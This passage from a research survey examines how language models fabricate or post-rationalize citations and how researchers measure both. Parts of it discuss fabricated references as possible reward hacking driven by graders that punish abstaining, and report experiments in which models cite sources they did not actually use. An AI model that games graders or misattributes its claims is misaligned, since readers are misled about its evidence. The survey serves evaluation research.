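A grader that checks every reference can still encourage bad ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer scores no worse, so a model with even a small chance of being right does better on average by guessing. They argue that false statements first arise in pretraining, because a model cannot always distinguish them from true ones, and persist because developers optimize models to do well on tests. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats this explanation as complementary to the one based on human preferences.

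The argument applies to references. Suppose a user asks for evidence that torvadine prevents strokes. The model has 90% confidence in its reference to the stroke trial and can add three more references, each with a 10% chance of being real and relevant. The table gives the model's expected score under three grading methods.

| How the grader scores references | Cites the trial only | Cites all four |
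|---|---|---|
| One point for each, without checking | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| One point for each sound one, no penalty for bad ones | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| One point for each sound one, minus one for each bad one | 0.8 | −1.6 |

Checking references greatly reduces the reward for padding the list, but only a penalty for bad ones removes it. If a sound reference earns one point and a bad one loses c points, adding a reference raises the expected score whenever its chance of being sound is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine points.

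Graders that award partial credit can have the same problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses WildBench, a test that scores answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" seems to score lower than a fair answer with minor hallucinations. A hurried grader may well consider one bad reference among four minor.

Models can give fewer citations when the prompt encourages them to admit uncertainty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested 12 models, some with post-training and some without, on 900 questions. With a plain prompt, 68% of answers contained a citation. This fell to 32% when the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, although changing a prompt differs from changing how developers grade a model during training.

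### The same model before and after post-training

Most evidence about how models cite comes from finished models, which have been through both pretraining and post-training. GPT-4o's preference for famous papers, for example, could come from either stage or both. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing versions of one model saved at different stages. A habit that comes from the corpus should already appear in the *base model*, which has had only pretraining, while one that comes from judges' preferences should grow when developers train on those preferences.

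The 12 models in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* are three base models and three later versions of each, so the later versions can be compared with the base models. The table shows averages across the three model families and all the prompts. The last column gives the odds that an answer contains a fabricated reference, relative to the odds for the base models.

| Stage | Answers with a citation | Citations per answer | Odds of a fabricated reference |
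|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 0.20 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 0.85 | 10 times |
| After preference training | 80% | 1.36 | 17 times |
| Finished model | 80% | 1.37 | 17 times |

The biggest jump came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples and no judge compares its answers. Preferences can therefore explain only part of the rise. The examples may teach the habit, since an answer that cites a paper the model never learned about trains it to write references it cannot recall. The model may also just have learned to do what users ask, and if it cannot check sources, it will invent some when users request them.

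Preference training then raised the number of citations per answer by 60%. We would expect this if judges favored well-cited answers, but the study did not examine the preference data, and the same training may have changed the answers in other ways. The study's automatic checker also missed 22% of the fabricated references in a hand-checked sample, so the differences between stages are more reliable than the exact rates.

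The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rate of fabrication is not evidence that they were careful. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, avoided this problem by asking for a fixed number of references. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, on 50 topics in computer science. Post-training hardly changed how well the model recalled references. When asked for 15 references, the base model got 2.3% of them right in every detail and the post-trained model 3.1%, while the shares of correct titles were 32.5% and 34.4%.

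The two studies suggest that pretraining largely determines how accurately a model can recall references, while post-training largely determines how readily it writes them regardless of accuracy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose results complicate this interpretation. When asked for citations, the first three base models mostly stopped citing, but Qwen2.5-72B fabricated references more often, as post-trained models do. The share of its answers with fabricated references rose from 48% with a plain prompt to 72%. The reason is unknown, but if Qwen's pretraining data already contained many chatbot-style answers, its base models are a poor guide to what models learn from ordinary text. Chen and colleagues' comparison also relied on a Qwen base model.

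Neither study measured mismatched citations, which are far more common than fabricated ones in the scientific literature. Chen and colleagues asked for papers on a topic, not papers that support a claim. The other study was designed to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but its checker never put a citation in that category.

Researchers would have to change the preferences to find out whether they cause either fault. They could train two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same pairs of answers. Judges who had read the cited sources would choose the preferred answers for the first copy, and judges who had not would choose them for the second. If the second copy cited worse, the judges' failure to check would be the cause. If both copies cited equally badly, the cause would more likely be the example answers or the corpus.

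## Measuring whether the source exists and supports the claim

Judges who never open the sources can reward citations that only look right. Measuring citation quality requires looking up each reference and comparing the source with the claim. A *research agent*, a system that runs many web searches and then writes a cited report, can produce more citations than anyone wants to check by hand. Researchers therefore leave most of the checking to programs, which also make mistakes.

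### Does the reference exist?

The usual method is to search for the reference in catalogues of published work. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, describe a program that does this. It splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches the catalogues Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the closest title. It measures closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other:

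similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer title)

Titles on different subjects can have a high similarity score. "Torvadine and stroke in older adults" becomes "Torvadine and sleep in older adults" with five changes in 36 characters, for a similarity of 86. So after finding a candidate, the program has a language model compare the other details as well and score the match from 0 to 10. A score below 1.25 means the reference is fabricated, and 7.25 or more means it is correct. Anything in between means the paper is real but the reference has wrong details.

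A simpler method is to ask a language model whether the reference is real. Khajavi and colleagues compared the two methods on 792 physics references. About a third were sound, and GPT-4o-mini had corrupted or invented the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three models they asked directly, had an average F1 of 68.7 from memory and 81.2 with web search. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 82.9, while the catalogue-based program reached 88.7. The program scored 98.3 on wholly invented references and 81.7 on real papers with a wrong year or author.

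References in real manuscripts are messier than these. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,889 sound references and 467 bad ones from real papers, counting a reference as bad if any key detail was wrong. Badalova and Mayr ran five free checking tools on 104 references from three documents. The table combines the two tests. The tools in the first five rows rely mainly on catalogues, and those in the next three are general-purpose models.

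| Checker | Bad references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 of 467 (78%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 of 467 (75%) | 756 of 2,889 (26%) |
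| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 of 467 (75%) | 412 of 2,889 (14%) |
| CiteAudit's own program | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones, so its warnings did not help identify bad references in these documents. The sample is small, though, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. Badalova and Mayr attribute much of the trouble to tools misreading references in PDFs and to gaps in the catalogues.

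CiteAudit's own program searches the web and scholarly databases, then uses a language model to compare the results with the reference. The general-purpose models did worse partly because they did not reliably search, even when Shi and colleagues told them to.

Shi and colleagues also built a larger artificial test by altering the details of real references. They argue that it behaves like the real one because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of bad references in both. But GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of sound references in the artificial test and 47% in the real one. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the artificial test but almost half of those from real manuscripts. An artificial benchmark can therefore give a fair estimate of how many bad references a checker catches while badly underestimating how many sound ones it flags. This is also a reason to doubt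 that Khajavi and colleagues' program would do as well outside their test.

Catalogues can also help prevent errors when references are first written. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with web search, giving them the titles and author names for 931 papers and asking for full references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, so the models were still relying on memory despite having search. When a program fetched the publisher's record and the model then revised its reference to match, 78.3% of the references were entirely correct.

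### Why most warnings can be false

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in counting quotation errors, because fabricated references are much rarer. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 published references are fabricated. This is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in 2025, although the audit in *The Lancet* found a far lower rate. Suppose also that a checker catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones:

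30 × 0.90 = 27 fabricated references flagged

9,970 × 0.01 ≈ 100 real references flagged

Only 27 of the 127 warnings (21%) are right, although the checker is wrong about just 1% of the references. For at least half of the warnings to be right, the checker could flag no more than 27 of the 9,970 real references, a false-alarm rate of about 0.27%.

None of the checkers in the table comes close to that. The next table shows how three of them would do on the same 10,000 references if they performed as they did in Shi and colleagues' test.

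| Checker | Fabricated references flagged, of 30 | Real references flagged, of 9,970 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own program | 29 | 514 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 1,422 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 4,759 | 0.5% |

The real lists would probably be longer, because many published references to real papers have a misprinted year or page, and a strict checker will flag some of those too.

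A checker with these faults can still save work. With the 90% checker, an editor would look up 127 references by hand instead of 10,000, and miss three fabricated ones. If a second checker made its mistakes independently of the first, running it on the 127 would leave about 24 fabricated references and one real one flagged. Their mistakes would probably overlap, though, because a real report missing from one catalogue is often missing from the others.

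The same checker's warnings are much more reliable on a reference list that a chatbot wrote from memory. If 3,000 of 10,000 references are fabricated, it flags 2,700 of them and only 70 real ones, so 97% of its warnings are right. An author can reasonably delete whatever it flags in a chatbot's draft, but a journal that rejected papers over a single warning would mostly reject the work of honest authors.

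### From a citing sentence to a verdict

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more steps than checking whether the source exists. The checker splits the text into claims, matches each claim to its reference, gets the source, finds the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the claim. A mistake at any step changes the final score.

Most studies treat each sentence as one claim, although a sentence can contain two. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example of a sentence stating that cups can be made of glass or plastic, with one reference for each material. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but both are good citations.

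It can also be unclear how much text a reference covers. A paragraph about torvadine might have three sentences and a single reference at the end. Liu and colleagues count only references inside the sentence, so at most one of the three sentences can be supported. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applies a reference to the uncited sentences before it, so all three could pass. But if the source supports only the last sentence, this method records two bad citations, even though the writer may not have meant the reference to cover the first two sentences.

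Researchers also have to decide which sentences need a source. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic," because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) exempts introductory phrases and summaries of claims that already have citations. An uncited paragraph that only summarizes cited claims would lower a system's score under the first rule but not the second.

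Paywalls and websites that block programs often prevent a citation checker from getting the source. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, and compared the results with a list of 102 articles that researchers had compiled by hand. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of them without a library login and 82 with one. Claude Code found 15 without a login and 79 with one. One publisher's site blocked Claude Code even from free articles, and some older articles existed online only as scanned images that a program couldn't search. Although the study tested searching rather than citation checking, a checker would meet the same obstacles.

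A checker that cannot open a source has to skip the citation or count it as bad. Skipping it leaves out much of the paywalled literature, and counting it as bad penalizes a writer for citing a subscription journal. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using the text that the research agent downloaded. This also protects against pages that change after the agent reads them, but it requires the agent's logs.

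Many checkers fall back on the abstract, which is usually free. Suppose the full text of the torvadine trial reported that the drug caused dizziness in 4% of patients, but the abstract didn't mention it. A checker with only the abstract would mark an accurate citation for dizziness as unsupported. It could also approve a claim that the abstract states without the qualifications given in the results section. Truncating a long source has similar effects. Onweller and colleagues gave their judge 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words, to decide whether the page was relevant. That is enough to recognize a topic, but a judge that used the same excerpt to check whether the page supports a claim would miss a result reported further down.

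Current models are good at finding passages. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the 102 articles, asked for a supporting quotation from each, and used a script to search the articles for the quotations. All 100 from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code were word for word, while Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. The tools were much worse at judging a passage's role in the article. Of 84 articles that mentioned the phrase only in passing, they classed between 40% and 79% as discussing it substantially. An exact quotation can also be attributed to the wrong document. In a longer synthesis, NotebookLM attributed to an article a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

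Judging support, the last step, depends on how researchers treat a source that backs only part of a claim. Reference B, the blood-pressure trial cited for a claim about strokes, could get a different grade in each study. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* counts a source that supports only the broader topic as partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a source as relevant if it backs some key points of the statement, so a lenient judge might accept B because it has the right drug and patients. Liu and colleagues would reject B because they credit partial support only when the sources together support the whole claim.

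Even a perfect judge of support would pass some false statements, because sources can be wrong. In the Spanish plume test, one tool described the plume as a moist layer. Several of the articles do the same, but the paper that first described the plume made it a layer of dry air above a moist one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, treats a source's adequacy as a separate question from whether it exists and supports the claim. Adequacy depends on things like the study's design, its age and the patients it covered.

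### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually summarize the verdicts as *citation recall*, the share of statements that their sources fully support, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that help to support their statements. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines both measures exactly for its ALCE benchmark. In ALCE, a language model checks whether the source text supports each statement.

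- A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, read together, support it. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation is *irrelevant* if its passage does not support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

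The scores for a text are the averages over all its statements and all its citations. Here is a short answer about torvadine:

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowers the risk of stroke | The stroke trial | 1 | 1 |
| It lowers blood pressure | The blood-pressure trial, the wheat paper | 1 | 1, 0 |
| It prevents heart attacks | The blood-pressure trial | 0 | 0 |
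| Most patients tolerate it well | None | 0 | |

Two of the four statements are supported, so recall is 2/4. Two of the four citations help support their statements, so precision is also 2/4. The blood-pressure trial counts as a good citation in the second row and a bad one in the third because each score applies to a claim paired with a source.

If the writer pads the first statement with three more papers on wheat, recall stays at 2/4 because the stroke trial still supports that statement. Precision falls to 2/7, or 29%, because only the same two of the now seven citations help. Recall alone would not reveal the padding. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the web for every statement would have high recall.

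ALCE does not penalize every kind of padding. If the writer adds three more trials that each show fewer strokes, each supports the statement on its own, so precision goes up. Gao and colleagues intended this, because people often cite several sources for an important claim and readers may want them.

The definition handles some claims that need two sources. If one paper shows that torvadine lowers blood pressure and another shows that it prevents strokes, a sentence making both claims needs both papers, so both count as relevant. But suppose the writer cites two blood-pressure trials along with the stroke trial. Neither blood-pressure trial supports the whole sentence alone, and the sentence is still supported if either one is removed. ALCE therefore counts both as irrelevant, for a precision of 1/3, even though the sentence needs one of them. Liu and colleagues would accept all three, because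 the sources together support the sentence and no single one does.

An answer can score high on both measures without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it. In Liu and colleagues' audit, the answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (r = −0.96), probably because some systems copied closely from pages that didn't quite answer the question.

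### What deployed systems score

In an early audit of commercial search assistants, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, and people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. These results are out of date because the models behind the assistants have long been replaced.

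SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) automatically checks whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, in its tests of seven models, 50–90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The first figure is higher because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole answer. If each statement has a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with five statements has only a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of passing. The models tested are now out of date.

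For research agents, the scores vary so much that the method of measurement must explain part of the difference.

| Study | What it tested | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, 2025 | Commercial agents | Cited claims that the page supports | 78–94% |
| DRACO, 2026 | Commercial agents on tasks from Perplexity users | Citation quality, by a detailed marking scheme | 65% for the best |
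| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | 11 leading commercial models as agents | Pairs of claim and citation in which the page supports the claim | 39–77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 2026 | Three open-source agents | Citation recall | 59%, 29% and 7% |

The first two rows come from a summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Onweller and colleagues report far lower scores, even though they took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench and tested newer models than those in its 2025 results. They applied each reference to earlier uncited sentences and failed any claim the judge was uncertain about, both of which lower scores.

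Among the 11 commercial models they tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the share that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. So a reader who opens a link and finds a page on the right topic still knows little about whether it supports the claim. Most of the failures seem to resemble the blood-pressure trial.

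Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below its predecessor, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. Developers have since replaced these models too. Their successors may well be better, but given these results, that would need to be measured.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of pages stayed on topic. They attribute the decline to information overload. The extra searching probably did cause the decline, since they changed only the limit, but information overload may not be the reason. An agent that reads more may write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones.

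Hirsch and colleagues looked for where errors arise. Each of their three agents is a team of models in which some search, some take notes, and one, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. The researchers checked each model's output against its input, so they could trace an unsupported sentence back to the step that introduced it.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three, 85% of the errors began with the orchestrator. Only about 31% of all AI-Q's errors were statements that the material did not support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the orchestrator had dropped a citation, given too few, or used notes that had none. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page. A sentence with one of these citation errors is as hard for a reader to check as an invented one, but it is more likely to be true.

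TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout, failed differently. About 95% of its errors were unsupported statements, typically a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a test of overall quality, so a grader who looked only at quality would have missed the difference.

Some of the bookkeeping errors are easy to prevent. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0% on a larger set of questions. Report quality did not change.

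### How well automatic judges agree with people

Most of these scores come from a language model acting as judge, so they are only as reliable as its verdicts. Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's judge with human readers and found that they agreed in 85.1% of cases for recall (κ = 0.70) and 77.6% for precision (κ = 0.53). Agreement on precision was lower because the judge could not recognize partial support. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a newer model, for a harder task that included naming the type of error. It matched the final human decision on 76% of 50 sentences (κ = 0.62), while two people working separately agreed somewhat more often (κ = 0.71). With only 50 sentences, the 76% could easily be off by 12 points in either direction.

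Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand. The changes probably improved it, but they do not report how often the final judge agreed with people, so their figures of 39–77% are harder to interpret than the others.

An imperfect judge is less of a problem when checking support than when searching for fabricated references, because unsupported citations are common enough that false alarms don't vastly outnumber them. Its errors still distort the scores. If a judge wrongly rejects 15% of supported statements, a perfect system would score 85%. But the judge can rank systems correctly if its errors affect them all equally. In ALCE, the judge and the human readers ranked the three systems they compared in the same order.

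The ranking becomes less reliable when a system uses the judge to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On one set of questions, this raised the judge's score by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score by only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the apparent gain therefore came from picking answers that the judge overrated.

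## Measuring whether the model used the source it cites

Checking whether a source supports a claim cannot detect post-rationalization, however accurate the check, because a model can produce a claim without using a source and then cite one that supports it. To test whether the model used the source, researchers have to change something in the documents or inside the model and see how this affects the answer and its citations.

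### What counts as use

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions. Suppose a model has retrieved a set of documents A and makes a statement s, for which it cites document a. The citation is faithful if

- a is one of the documents in A,
- a supports s, and
- a causally affected s.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, separates the statement from the claim behind it. A model may attach its citation to only the words "Carl Weathers" when the claim is that Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The cited document must support and affect that claim, not just contain the words.

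The third condition depends on what the model would have written without the document, which nobody can determine from a single answer. Some systems fail it because they write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, as the chatbot in Ding and colleagues' trust experiment did. A system that reads the documents before it answers may still fail it.

If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different document or its memory. Adding irrelevant material should also leave the citations unchanged if the answer stays the same.

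### Planting the model's own words

The planting probe tests whether a model chooses its citations by matching words rather than by evidence. Researchers ask the model a question, copy a few words from its cited answer into a document it did not cite for those words, and ask again. If the model now cites the altered document, it chose that citation by matching words.

Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed, the model named Carl Weathers and cited two documents. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. On the second run, the model cited the Nixon passage along with the original two documents.

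| Where the researchers planted the words | Runs that repeated the statement | Runs that cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A document from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

These rates leave out the 30–37% of runs in which the original statement did not reappear. They also do not show how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control. They define

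attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

where the control run has the same passages without the planted words. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to answer from five passages and end each sentence with exactly one citation. They planted four consecutive words from the answer and counted a hit only if the sentence that made the original claim now cited the altered passage.

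In their main test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The control rate here is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original input, and a model that always picks the most likely token then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. For passages from unrelated questions, they had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%.

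The control made the most difference when the researchers planted words in a passage the answer already cited elsewhere and counted any citation of that passage. The model cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time, but it cited the unaltered passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages the answer cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting the words raised the rate by 11–20 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the planted statement, so this problem should not explain their 55%.

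The table gives the attributable rates from the main test. The last three columns are search agents built from the same base model.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

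On the Wikipedia questions, about one in eight of the base model's citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 57% for Command R+. The format probably explains part of the gap, because Command R+ could add the altered document to its list, while the Qwen model had to replace its original citation. Nobody knows why the rate was so low on web pages, though the answers there were longer.

### What a moved citation proves

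In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the base model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from an article on Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, "Christmas with the Joker". The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still in the input.

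Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read such cases. The altered passage contains the words, so a model instructed to answer only from the passages may be following that instruction. They have not checked by hand how often this applies. This reading is somewhat plausible in the Batman example, since a passage about the Joker that ends "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer. The Ledger article was clearly the better source, but the model may have read the altered passage and relied on it.

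Citing Nixon's speech is harder to justify, because a bare name at the end gives no information about *Rocky*. The tests with unrelated passages are therefore clearer evidence that models match words, and they gave the lower rates, 12% for Command R+ and 2–11% for the Qwen model.

A moved citation also shows only how the model chose it. The Qwen model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article on both runs. The probe can find citations that are wrong about where a claim came from, but it cannot show that the claim came from memory.

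### Training for right answers

The three agents show whether a model that learns to find correct answers also learns to cite the sources it used. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers that matched a reference. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but none of the agents' rewards depended on citations.

The agents did no better than their base model. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, and in that one the agent did worse, with R-Search's rate on RAGTruth 3 points higher than the base model's. Khan and Bhuyan had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a 7-point drop would have halved the base model's rate, so they could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement.

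The agents had learned to search repeatedly, but the experiment gave every model the same five passages and no way to look for more. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, so their citations were not evaluated on quite the same set of questions. All three agents came from one base model, and the experiment did not include a version with the same fine-tuning but without reinforcement learning. The result fits the expectation that training does not improve what it does not reward, but the test was narrow.

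### Changing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested faithfulness by taking a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replacing it with a false one throughout the passages, and asking the question again. The model is following the passages if it gives the false number and relying on memory if it repeats the original.

When the passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages. When they gave 1967 as the release year of the first iPhone, the same model wrote that it came out on June 29, 1967.

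In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, 1.2% of the claims tested came from memory, compared with 13.3% in the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation. The rate was about the same for claims from the passages, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell where a claim came from.

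The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the shift was 2–5 years and in 16.3% when it was 120–200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and a model that does so may still have used the unaltered passage. Small shifts are therefore the better measure, but even they measure how a model handles a contradiction, which is not quite the same as how it wrote its first answer.

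Small oversights can also distort the test. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true year there. This raised the apparent rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether programs that judge if a passage supports a claim could identify the claims the model made from memory. They scored each program by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Four small programs averaged 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it says, but that can't fully explain the result. The altered passages contradicted every claim from memory, so a better program should have detected the mismatch. In ordinary use, though, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, and when they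 do, even a perfect program can't tell which one the model used.

### Deleting the source

A simpler test is to delete a source and see whether the answer changes. Jain and Vedam (2026) did this in *CUE-R* with 200 questions that each require facts from more than one article. They removed one passage per question, usually one that the model had reported using. The share of correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B fell from 58.5% to 28.5%, and GPT-5.2's share fell from 69% to 48% on 100 questions. Duplicating the passage instead of removing it made almost no difference.

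So the models did depend on many of their passages. But when an answer stays the same after the researchers delete a passage, the reason is often unclear. For example, a model might state that torvadine prevents strokes, cite the stroke trial, and give the same answer after the researchers delete the trial.

| Situation | Did the model use the trial? | After the deletion | What the test suggests |
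|---|---|---|---|
| No other document reports strokes, and the model knows nothing about the drug | Yes | The claim disappears | Used |
| A second document reports the same result | Yes | The claim remains | Not used, which is wrong |
| The model also knows the result from training | Yes | The claim remains | Not used, which is wrong |
| The model answered from memory | No | The claim remains | Not used |

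The last three rows look the same from outside. Jain and Vedam removed two supporting passages, first separately and then together, and found real cases like the second. In 7 of 51 questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. The third row must also be common, because Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the questions correctly with no passages.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) uses the deletion test to label sources. Its program deletes each source in turn and scores how much the answer and its citations change. It labels a cited source with little effect a "hallucinated citation", which is too harsh, because a good source can have little effect when another good source agrees with it. The program also sets the threshold for influence at the median score for each question, so about half the sources will normally count as influential however the model used them.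 In the paper's one worked example, seven uncited sources affected the output and one cited source barely did. Faizan and Alharthi left the deletion test out of their evaluation of 7,405 questions because it would have needed about 11 runs per question.

A changed answer can mislead too, since many models choose words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the input of a model that forecasts events, and reran the original prompts to measure this normal variation. Across 1,303 deletions, changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the model's written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). The study concerns explanations, not citations, but it shows the same kind of gap between what influences a model's answer and what the model says influenced it.

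Abbas and colleagues tested deletion against the labels from their altered dates. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54–0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. The best approach compared the probability the model gave the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

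Even that method mostly detects what a model already knows. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when it was given altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those claims. Knowing a fact made a model more likely to answer from memory, but it usually still used the document. If a developer used the method to flag the most suspicious claims, more than half the flags would be wrong for every model tested.

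### Looking inside the model

The tests so far infer what a model did from how its output changes. Van Dort and Heuss instead looked at a model's internal activity, using *activation patching*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. When the question asked for the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the irrelevant one was a sentence of the same form about something else.

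After writing the answer, the model can either open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a period. Let D be the model's raw score for the bracket minus its score for the period. The researchers copied the internal activity at one point from one run into the other and measured how far D moved:

score = (D after patching − D with irrelevant document) / (D with relevant document − D with irrelevant document)

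Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and patching one component raises the −2 to 1. The score is then 3/6, so the patch restored half of the preference for citing.

One of the most influential points was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question's text is the same in both runs, but the model processes it after the document, so its internal activity there can reflect whether the name has already appeared. Swapping that activity was enough to restore or break the citing behavior. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential, although one would expect it to be if the model cited because it had taken the answer from the document.

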